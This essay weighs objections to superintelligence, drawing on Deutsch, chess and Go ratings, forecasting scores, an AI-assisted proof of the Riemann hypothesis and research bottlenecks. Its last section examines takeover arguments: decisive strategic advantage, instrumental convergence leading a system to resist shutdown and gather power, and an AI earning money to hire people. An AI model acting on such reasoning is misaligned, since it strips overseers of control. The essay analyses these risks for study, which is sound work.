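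Chess shows how much the quality of a program matters. In 1997 Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, examined fewer than 20,000 a second and won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a score that would have been excellent even for the world's best players. A person could in principle run the same program with pencil and paper, but at one position a minute, without sleep, each second of the phone's work would take up to two weeks.

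Patel challenges Deutsch by pointing to differences in ability among people. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asks whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch says yes, except for people with brain damage, though they would first have to learn a culture of logic and science. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Patel replies that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that people's brains differ in their hardware. Deutsch thinks such studies can't rule out unknown influences, such as a trait that affects how parents treat a child.

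People with equally universal brains perform very differently, whatever the cause. morningstar-daemon's *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's view to a claim that all computers are equally capable because each could run any program given unlimited time and memory. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a machine could meet his definition even if people could eventually follow its every thought.

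### Whether better equipment makes a better mind

Another argument is that machines will outperform us without being superintelligent. People who predict superintelligence usually point to faster processing, larger memories and instant sharing of knowledge. According to this argument, these are all better equipment for the same kind of thinking, so we should call such a machine "super-equipped" instead. In one version, there are only eight basic ways any mind can deal with scarce resources, missing information or conflicting demands, so a mind that does all eight as well as possible has reached the ceiling.

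We can't judge from a list this general how close people are to the ceiling. A beginner and a chess champion both look ahead, judge positions and choose moves, but the champion wins every game. Even if the list is complete, a machine might do all eight things far better than we do.

Defenders of the argument also ask why we should call a result intelligent if nobody could explain it to people, even in principle. But a result can be explainable in principle and still take people years to follow. Software can also confirm that a mathematical proof is correct before anyone understands it.

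A machine that thought exactly as a very capable person does, but fit a century of thought into each year, would differ from that person only in degree. Yet in three years it could solve a problem that needs 300 years of connected work by one mind, which is longer than any person lives. Three hundred people working for a year couldn't solve it either if each step depended on the one before. A participant in the forum discussion makes the same point about memory, arguing that a limit on how much we can hold in mind is in effect a limit on which theories we can consider.

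The difference in degree therefore affects which problems get solved, though it matters less for work that has to wait for experiments.

Deutsch's fifth step is that people could speed up too. Patel doubts that expanding a brain's speed and memory would be easy. Nobody can do it now, whereas engineers can speed up a program by moving it to a better computer. But if Deutsch is right and people do keep up with the machines, those people would far outperform everyone alive today. His argument is therefore a reason to think that people could improve along with the machines, not that present human ability is near the ceiling.

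### Broad superiority as a free lunch

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks the dispute comes down to two pictures of intelligence. In the "deistic" picture, intelligence is effectively one quantity, with rocks at the bottom and a nearly all-knowing AI at the top. In the "evolutionary" picture, each intelligence is adapted to a small subset of all possible problems, much as each species is adapted to its surroundings. Hoel prefers the evolutionary picture, which he says "doesn't really allow for a superintelligence". He argues that no mind could be better than ours at everything, because under the no-free-lunch theorems, any method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on the rest.

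But human tasks are a tiny part of the problems these theorems cover, so a machine could outperform humans on every human task and do worse on problems that nobody will ever face.

Hoel's evolutionary picture contains a better argument, which doesn't depend on the theorems. Real minds have limited resources, so time or brain tissue that goes to one skill isn't available for another. But this trade-off gets milder as resources grow. If a brain has 100 units of capacity, a machine has 1,000, and each divides its capacity equally among ten skills, the brain has 10 units for each skill and the machine has 100. The machine faces a trade-off too, but it can still be better at every skill. It would lose this advantage only if extra capacity had stopped helping, or if it used its capacity at most a tenth as efficiently as the brain.

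Evolution rewarded good thinking only where it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Hoel observes that every human, even Einstein, would get a low Legg–Hutter score, because people are bad at most possible problems, such as picking out pairs of identically coloured pixels on a screen. So adaptation to a niche explains why people are good at some things, but it gives no reason to think that nothing could be better at them.

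### How narrow the human range is

Yudkowsky has long argued that the gap between the least and most intelligent people is tiny compared with the whole range of possible minds. On this view, a machine that reached the bottom of the human range could soon pass the top. AGI Friday defends the same argument, though its author came to think that how fast machines cross the human range matters less than how intelligent they eventually become.

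Evidence from chess suggests that the range of human ability is not narrow. A program first beat a person in a tournament in 1967, when it defeated an ordinary amateur, and Deep Blue beat the world champion thirty years later. Programs crossed the human range much faster in Go, moving from strong amateur play to beating champions within a few years. How wide the range looks also depends on the scale used to measure it, so no single answer will hold for intelligence in general.

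Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence relies on a different comparison, between people and other animals. Our brains are only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and are made of similar cells, yet the gap in ability is enormous. The argument is that a similar gap could open above us. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that it would be a convenient coincidence if the obstacles to better AI stopped it near the human level.

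Deutsch has two answers to this. First, he argues that the gap between humans and other animals came from a single jump, to the ability to create explanations, which can't happen again. Second, he thinks our ancestors could already think creatively hundreds of thousands of years ago, yet their societies hardly changed from one generation to the next. Much of our lead over chimpanzees therefore comes from knowledge that people have accumulated and passed on, so comparing brains alone overstates what a better brain would do.

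If this second answer is right, though, a large gap can open between two groups with equally good brains just because one accumulates knowledge faster. Machines may be able to accumulate it faster than humans do.

### Advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of AI systems besides the larger working memory, copying and shared experience discussed earlier. A language model can already take in several books in seconds. A system can follow many lines of thought at once, and it can move to a better computer, in some cases perhaps without stopping. Developers can also save it, pause it and start more copies as needed, so they can turn one expert that took years to train into a thousand in an afternoon.

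Genewein and colleagues explain that identical copies of an AI system can share the changes that learning makes to them, as well as records of what happened. If 1,000 copies each spent a day on different medical cases and combined the results perfectly, each would gain almost three years of experience. A thousand human doctors would have to share their experience by writing up their cases and reading each other's reports.

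Perfect sharing is unlikely. Genewein and colleagues caution that an agent may not be able to learn how to make decisions just by watching another agent, because it can't see what would have happened after a different choice. They also discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication helps people think. Because we can take in and pass on so little, we have to compress what we know into general ideas. A machine without this limit may need such ideas less, and may not form them. Language models seem to pick up many human ideas from human text, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

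None of these advantages would help at a task that people already do as well as it can be done, so we have to look at particular tasks to see how much room for improvement each one leaves.

### Margins in chess and Go

Chess has the best records. In the Elo system, a player with a lead of *D* rating points should score on average

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With equal ratings, the formula gives 50%. A lead of 400 points gives about 91%, and a lead of 800 gives about 99%. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882, the highest that any person has reached, and the best programs have ratings of about 3,600 on computer lists. The two sets of ratings are only roughly comparable, because top programs rarely play people under tournament conditions, but they suggest a lead of 700 to 800 points. A champion who drew one game in 50 and lost the others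 would score 1%, which matches the upper end of that range.

Draws limit how much higher chess ratings can go. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. The strongest programs already draw so often against each other that organisers make them start from unbalanced positions. If one of them drew 90% of its games against a perfect player and lost the rest, it would score 45%, and the perfect player's rating would be only about 35 points higher. Chess allowed play far better than the best human's, but today's programs may be close to the limit.

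In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even contest measures the gap in skill. Top professionals can compete evenly with the best programs when given a handicap of about two or three stones. In 2019 Lee Sedol, a former world champion, played three games against the program HanDol. He won one and lost one with a two-stone handicap, and lost the game without a handicap. A gap of two or three stones is small compared with the more than 30 that separate beginners from professionals, but it is enough for the program to win nearly every game without a handicap, unless its opponent exploits the kind of blind spot described earlier.

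### Margins in forecasting and persuasion

Researchers often score forecasts by squaring the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average over many questions is the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its test of predictions about events that haven't happened yet. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.081, ahead of the best AI model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101. That comparison is more than a year old, and much stronger models have come out since.

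The ceiling on forecasting depends on how predictable events are. If an event has an 8% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 8%, and its expected Brier score is 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.074. On a set of questions like this, the superforecasters' score of 0.081 would be almost at the limit, and no machine could beat them by much. If most of their error comes from things they could have found out, a machine could do much better.

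A recent example of the second kind comes from mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that AI would help to solve another Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a $1 million reward, by the end of 2026. A proof of one of them appeared in November. This doesn't prove bad judgement, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. But anyone who had followed the work inside Anthropic that October would probably have given a much higher figure, so better information would have helped the forecasters more than better reasoning.

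Machines have a clearer lead in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This lead is large, but it can't grow indefinitely. If canvassers got 20% of people to donate, even a perfect persuader could raise that share only fivefold, and the amounts would depend on what donors could afford.

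### Research mathematics and the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, and these points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

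Caution was warranted because in October 2025 an OpenAI manager had wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of a list of such problems didn't know about.

This time independent checks came within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. A program can confirm that code proves the stated theorem, but someone must also make sure that the stated theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two separate tools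 matched the statement to the definition already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Several independently written checking programs accepted the proof, so all of them would have to have missed any error.

The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has since compressed the code to about 76,000 lines.

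A proof can be correct without being well understood. Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of the mathematics. On December 4 the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) described the proof as formally verified and the expected path to human understanding as "arduous". The institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize, and its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

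Other claims from the same months have weaker support:

| Claim | Announced in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an outside force | September | Mathematicians are still studying it |
| OpenAI: about 700 results released together | October | Many have Lean proofs, others don't |
| Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster: Navier–Stokes, with no outside force | November | No public confirmation of a full check |
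| Alpöge and Claude: Riemann hypothesis | November | Formally verified, not yet understood |

The November paper on Navier–Stokes depends on a numerical certificate that its creators hadn't released when Hindustan Times reported on it in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. The Riemann proof, by contrast, has been verified. It also shows that the weaker "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis, which OpenAI said in October one of its models had proved, is true.

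This result doesn't show clearly how far machines are ahead of people. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, while Alpöge's timeline runs from early October to the middle of November. But the work in those weeks relied on earlier mathematicians' discoveries, and the result belongs to a team. Alpöge chose the approach and found a simpler problem to start from. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied steps in fields he didn't know well. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has written a rival draft of more than 900 pages. It has gaps, but if he can repair them, people were much closer to a proof than the 167 years suggest.

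Deutsch could point out that mathematicians expect to understand the proof eventually, as his theory predicts. But machines could still be far ahead of humans, because following a proof is much easier than finding one.

### Which tasks leave room above people

People fall furthest short of the ceiling in tasks that have far more possibilities than a person can examine and require a long series of correct steps, such as chess, Go and mathematical proof. Small improvements at each step add up, so a player who chooses slightly better moves wins nearly every game.

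As with the coin tosses and fault-finding tests described earlier, a machine has little room to outperform people when chance or missing facts decide the outcome, or when people already use the best method. The same is true when the result has a fixed maximum and people are close to it. Such tasks are a problem for the strongest claims about superintelligence. Common Dreams quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warning of a machine "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". If superforecasters score 0.081, no forecaster can improve on that a thousandfold unless almost everything about the future can be known in advance. But a machine could be far better than people at proofs and only slightly better at predicting elections.

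Games are a poor guide to most work in one respect, because their rules are clear and a program can learn by playing millions of games against itself. Mathematics is much more useful to people than chess, but it has the same advantage, since Lean accepts or rejects every proof. The Riemann result is therefore strong evidence that there is room above human ability in serious intellectual work with checkable answers, as well as in games. In thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky predicts that the methods will carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. But *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that such a model might still struggle to plan a wedding.

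Tasks without a quick test are harder for machines to learn, and it is also harder to measure how well anyone does them. But this doesn't mean that people are near the ceiling. Nobody can replay thirty years of a city's history with a different transport plan, so we don't know how far the best planners' work falls short of the best possible plan. The gap may be very large, since planners rarely find out which of their decisions were mistakes.

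## How much power greater intelligence gives

If someone did find a far better transport plan for a city, they would still have to win approval for it, pay for it and build it. Some critics therefore accept that machines could become much more intelligent than people but doubt that this would change much. Their argument runs:

1. Results depend on several inputs, such as thinking, experiments, equipment, money and other people's cooperation.
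2. When one input is scarce, adding more of another achieves little.
3. For most important goals, thinking isn't the scarce input, or would stop being scarce once machines supplied it.
4. Therefore, a far more intelligent system would achieve little more than people do.

This argument holds however high the ceiling on intelligence is. Its weak point is the unstated assumption that nobody can use intelligence to get more of the other inputs or to need less of them.

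### Progress that waits for experiments

The last of the five claims in Kelly's essay for The Technium is a version of this argument. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the published research and thinking about it, and that even if the best physicists became 1,000 times smarter, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

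Kelly also doubts that simulations could replace such experiments. A simulation runs faster than the real thing only if it leaves something out, and researchers then need real experiments to check whether the omission mattered. But a model can leave out nearly everything and still be accurate enough. Astronomers, for example, can predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring almost every detail of the planets.

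Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* gives a different reason for doubt. A chess program sees the whole board when it looks ahead, but people often have to decide with limited information.

Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly and objects mainly to the idea that progress would be instant. His claim would still hold if AI produced a century of progress in ten years, so it doesn't show that greater intelligence would achieve little.

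### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide intelligence into capability and power, which roughly match the performance and power over events described earlier. They complain that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are slippery concepts that have clouded our reasoning about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more human work to consist of directing AI systems.

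*Automatic Authorities* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of power. "Power to" is the ability to bring about results, and "power over" is a relation between one party and another. An AI system that designs a new antibiotic increases doctors' power to cure infections without gaining power over anyone. A foolish head of state may still have power over millions of people. Even so, *Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that much of the race to build superhuman AI rests on the idea that intelligence equals power.

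Resources can outweigh a large advantage in skill. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* points out that a superintelligence with only its king and pawns would lose at chess to a casual player with a full set of pieces. A much smaller handicap can also be enough, such as two or three stones in Go.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better model can't make a hospital adopt a new treatment. They say that such limits exist and that they should, so their position is partly a recommendation. Companies may not follow it, because an assistant that can spend money and run equipment is more useful than one that can only give advice.

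### Individual intellect and accumulated culture

People who expect superintelligence to be very powerful often point to our own species. AI Impacts, a research group, summarises the argument as follows: humans dominate other animals because we think and coordinate better, and AI will dominate us because it will be like a new species that does both better than we do. One reply is that more intelligent animals aren't generally more dominant. Chimpanzees are endangered, for instance, while rats live on every continent except Antarctica. Another reply, which Deutsch also makes, is that much of our lead over other animals comes from accumulated knowledge.

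*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) illustrates the importance of accumulated knowledge by comparing a genius in the Stone Age with an average American today. The genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks and electronics from across the world. Most of that difference came from the intelligence of all the people who lived in between.

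The computer scientists Barak and Edelman similarly argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that the crucial difference between Newton and Archimedes is that Newton lived later and could build on more discoveries.

A brilliant individual has little power without a culture to draw on. But an AI system could draw on ours, since it can read most of what people have written. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that our cognitive abilities give us the power to transform the world when combined with inherited culture and technology. Access to culture is not enough without the ability to use it, which is why a chimpanzee would gain nothing from a library.

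However, not all of our culture is written down. In his newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for chip-making machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody knows exactly how Zeiss does this, because the method consists of many small tricks spread among its employees. An AI couldn't learn these tricks from books, but Smith thinks it could develop this kind of knowledge quickly by using sensors throughout a factory and trying many small changes.

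### Amodei's five limiting factors

In 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed a way to judge these arguments one field at a time. Economists speak of the marginal return to an input, meaning how much one more unit of it adds when the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei asks the same question about intelligence, and lists five factors that could limit its returns:

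- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Over time, an AI system could find quicker substitutes, such as tests on cells in a dish that replace tests on live animals.
- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A more intelligent system might not choose much better, but it could help people build a larger accelerator sooner.
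- *Intrinsic complexity.* Chaotic systems would remain hard to predict even for a very powerful AI, so this factor is harder to work around.
- *Constraints from people.* Laws, habits and governments slow change. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both worked. An AI system could help to improve the rules for clinical trials, for example, but it would still need people to agree.
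- *Physical laws.* No system can get around limits such as the speed of light. It can only find designs that come closer to them.

Amodei expects the other factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first, and then less and less as the system finds ways around them.

Smith is more hopeful about complexity. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of human communication and made little progress, yet language models now write fluently. He suggests that other systems, perhaps including economies or turbulent air, may follow patterns too complicated for people to grasp but not for AI. If so, AI could predict some of what looks chaotic to us.

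Amodei guesses that AI would speed up progress in biology at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of discoveries would take five to ten. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in the field. He thinks a shortage of talent limits these discoveries, because the same few researchers often make several of them. Scientists also knew of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone adapted it for general gene editing.

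This evidence is suggestive at best. Researchers who make one discovery attract more money and better students, which helps them make the next. Some of the 25 years may also have been spent waiting for other things, such as larger databases of DNA sequences.

Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. As a rough rule, researchers need a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. A much better drug could therefore pass its trials much faster, as the mRNA vaccines for COVID did in nine months. But a better drug would not shorten the wait for a side effect that takes five years to appear.

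### A worked example of a bottleneck

Suppose a drug project takes ten years. Researchers spend five years thinking and five years running ten six-month experiments that have to happen in order. If a machine makes the thinking instantaneous, the project still takes five years, so it finishes only twice as fast.

But a more intelligent machine might also redesign the project. Suppose it chooses experiments so well that four are enough, then finds a method that cuts each of the first three from six months to two. The fourth is a test on patients and still takes six months.

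| Change | Thinking | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 10 of 6 months | 10 years | |
| Thinking becomes instantaneous | 0 | 10 of 6 months | 5 years | 2 times |
| Only four experiments are necessary | 0 | 4 of 6 months | 2 years | 5 times |
| A quicker method for the first three | 0 | 3 of 2 months, 1 of 6 months | 1 year | 10 times |

Most of the gain comes from better rather than faster thinking. The test on patients now takes half of the remaining year, so the project can't exceed 20 times its original speed unless the machine can shorten or avoid that test.

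The better people have planned a project, the less a machine can improve it by redesigning it. An engineer who already finds faults by ruling out half the possible causes with each test leaves little to improve. There is probably more room for improvement in medicine, where researchers disagree about which experiments are worth doing.

A company with cheap machine labour could also run more projects. If it started 100 at once, each with the original ten experiments, none would finish in less than five years, but the company could end up with as many as 100 new drugs instead of one. It would also need 100 times as many laboratories and patients, which might then be in short supply. Amodei thinks many discoveries in biology don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.

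### Studies of effort and output

Early evidence from software suggests that bottlenecks already matter. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

As in the bottleneck example, suppose that AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and left all other work unchanged. A 30% rise in releases would then imply that coding had previously taken about 36% of the time, and even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56%. This is only a rough guide, because 180% is the largest increase found and programmers may have used AI to write code that nobody needed. Downloads also depend on how much new software people want, so they could fail to rise even if the software improved.

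Narayanan and Kapoor's guide offers one explanation for results like these. Earlier technologies have already sped up the parts of a job that were easy to speed up, so the tasks AI takes over are unlikely to be the bottleneck. The remaining delays often come from regulation or other outside constraints. In law and scientific research, competition can also cancel the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer arguments, the court may decide no more cases than before.

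Capability tests can miss these problems. Narayanan notes in a presentation that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

Manual skill may be another bottleneck in laboratory work. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus in a laboratory. About half could use AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. The core series of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the other group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and its chance of success on a typical task was estimated, from the combined results, at about 1.4 times the other group's. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have made no difference or even lowered the chance of success.

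Those completion rates correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. It ran from June to August 2025 and used models much weaker than today's. It also tested whether AI helps beginners, but a superintelligence might direct experts or control laboratory robots.

### Whether intelligence helps with long-term strategy

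Barak and Edelman think intelligence helps most with work that someone can judge soon after it is finished, such as software or a bridge design. They expect diminishing returns in long-term strategy, because the actions of many people over many years are too chaotic to predict. An "AI engineer" would therefore be much more useful than an "AI CEO".

In one thought experiment, a company's AI chief executive follows a plan that makes no measurable progress until the end and has no short explanation. The board would have to trust the AI blindly. An AI adviser that explained how each decision would raise sales or market share would be easier to supervise, and people could still make the decisions.

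They support this view with cognitive scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, and doctors about 1.2. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors despite scoring lower. But executives' scores rose with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest firms to 0.6 and then 0.85. This pattern would be surprising if intelligence made no difference to leadership. We can also learn little about a machine far outside the human range from differences between Swedish men.

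Barak and Edelman also argue that we should compare long-term AI systems with people who have their own AI tools, rather than people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar comparison when they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections. They treat human ability as growing with our tools, so better AI would improve both sides. But this helps people keep up only while they still contribute something. As Barak and Edelman acknowledge, people have become unnecessary in chess, so adding a person to a strong program would make little difference.

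### How a small advantage can grow

A small advantage can add up over many contests, even if chance mostly decides each one. Suppose two companies compete for 100 units of money, and each contest moves one unit from the loser to the winner until one company has everything. A company that starts with ten units and has an even chance of winning each contest will end up with all the money 10% of the time. If its chance of winning each contest is 55%, it will end up with all the money about 87% of the time.

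The initial stake also matters. If the company had the same advantage but started with one unit, it would win everything only about 18% of the time, because a few early losses would ruin it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) makes a related point with an economic model in which an AI has to take resources from weaker people before it has the power to take them from stronger ones.

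This calculation assumes that the rival never learns, finds allies or refuses to compete. Real rivals would probably do all three if they noticed what was happening. But the advantage might also grow. Ord warns that if AI systems improve their successors, the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind could widen, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Small forces have sometimes defeated much larger ones. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men, although tens of thousands of Inca soldiers were camped nearby. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. The Spanish were no more intelligent than their opponents, but they had steel weapons and horses. Smallpox also killed much of the population, and Cortés relied on tens of thousands of local allies. Other expeditions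 failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived.

The conquests support Grace's view that accumulated knowledge and technology matter more than individual intellect. They also show that a small group with better technology can gain power quickly by exploiting other people's conflicts. A superintelligence might invent such technology or find allies in such conflicts, but we can't judge from these cases how likely that is.

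A superintelligence could act in the world without a body. Through the online interfaces that Amodei describes, it could earn money by remote work and pay people to do physical jobs. If a million copies each made a profit of $10 an hour, they would earn $240 million a day. However, so much new labour would soon push prices down, and the money would normally go to the AI's owner.

Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence makes an AI much more persuasive, and point out that being far smarter than a dog doesn't help you much when you try to take its bone. But a dog can't understand an offer or an argument, and AI has already outperformed professional canvassers at raising money from people.

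### Estimating how hard particular technologies are

Both sides rely mostly on general arguments and analogies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has estimated how difficult it would be for such systems to develop specific technologies. Some people expect AI to produce molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a few years of automating AI research. They can be right only if AI becomes very capable and a lack of capable workers is the main obstacle to these technologies.

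Epoch AI suggests that researchers choose one technology and define it precisely, then state how many AI systems there are, how fast they work and what equipment they control. They can then estimate how long development would take or what resources it would need. Epoch AI found only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour. He calculated that it could double in size within weeks.

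Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can predict future engineering so far ahead with examples of people who did. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before the first rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples because they succeeded, and that a full list of attempts might look much worse. But Tsiolkovsky only had to show that space travel was feasible, which is easier than predicting when it would happen.

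We also don't need to know how a superintelligence would think. If a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter systems could too. If the expert-level systems couldn't, smarter ones might still find a method the researchers had missed. But the study would show which steps the smarter systems would have to shorten or avoid.

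## What each objection does to arguments about catastrophic risk

Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything. Others assume only a machine that is good at a few dangerous things, or one that is about as capable as a person and easy to copy. Critics often treat an objection to superintelligence as an answer to all these arguments. For example, an article in Persuasion opposes a treaty to ban superintelligence, arguing that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and that self-improvement always levels off. The article concludes that fears of a machine takeover are unrealistic, but it also grants that people could use AI to design deadly new viruses. A machine could help with that without ranking high on any general scale of intelligence.

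### The argument that needs a large lead

Bostrom made the best-known argument in *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky and Soares defended a version of it in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline, it runs:

1. Developers build a system that far exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains.
2. The system's goals differ from ours.
3. It gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all opposition.
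4. Therefore, people permanently lose control, and their future depends on what the system wants.

Bostrom supports the claim about goals with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis implies only that intelligence doesn't rule out harmful goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that harmful goals are to be expected, because developers adjust a model's parameters until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce that behaviour.

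The claim about strategic advantage also relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an agent will usually be better able to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it stays switched on, improves itself and acquires resources. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would therefore have a reason to resist shutdown and gather power, even if it had no hostility towards people.

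### How much of this argument each objection removes

The objection from scale weakens the step from general ability to strategic advantage. If abilities are separate, anyone making the argument has to show that the machine is strong in each ability a takeover requires.

But only a few abilities matter for power. Bostrom lists six: intelligence amplification (making itself more intelligent), strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system with an independent 90% chance of beating people in each would have about a 53% chance of beating them in all six, compared with about 1 in 38,000 for a list of 100 domains. The objection therefore weakens this argument much less than it weakens the claim that a machine will outdo us at everything.

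The objection from resources mostly affects when superintelligence would arrive, but it also affects how far ahead one system could get. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the leader has about 3.2 times as much as the rival. If growth falls to 50% a year, the leader has only about 1.2 times as much, which makes a decisive advantage less likely. Several AI systems could still displace people together without any one of them defeating the others. The delay itself would reduce the risk only if people used it to learn how to control such systems.

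The objection from the ceiling would weaken arguments about catastrophic risk the most if it held for every task, because no machine could then "far exceed" us at anything, but the evidence supports it only for some tasks. People may be near the limit at predicting some kinds of event, so a plan that depended on a long chain of exact predictions would probably fail even if a superintelligence made it. People are well below the limit in mathematical proof. Hacking is similar to proof because there are far more possibilities than a person can examine, and an attacker can quickly test whether an attack works. A small lead can also decide a long series of contests if the weaker side keeps playing.

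Doubts about how much power intelligence gives apply to the same step in the risk argument as the ceiling objection. A system that needs factories, money and human help can't gain a decisive advantage by thinking alone.

None of these objections affects the claim that the system's goals would differ from ours. A critic who accepts all three could still expect a machine to have the wrong goals but lack the ability to achieve them.

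### Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, challenge how the argument for existential risk treats goals. They reduce the argument to two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true on some reading, but both are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

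Müller and Cannon argue that when people imagine a machine beyond our control, they imagine *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find effective ways to reach a given goal. If the two premises concern different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

Müller and Cannon then look for a single meaning of "intelligence" that would make both premises true. General intelligence doesn't seem to work, because people can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life, so a mind much greater than ours should also be able to revise its goals.

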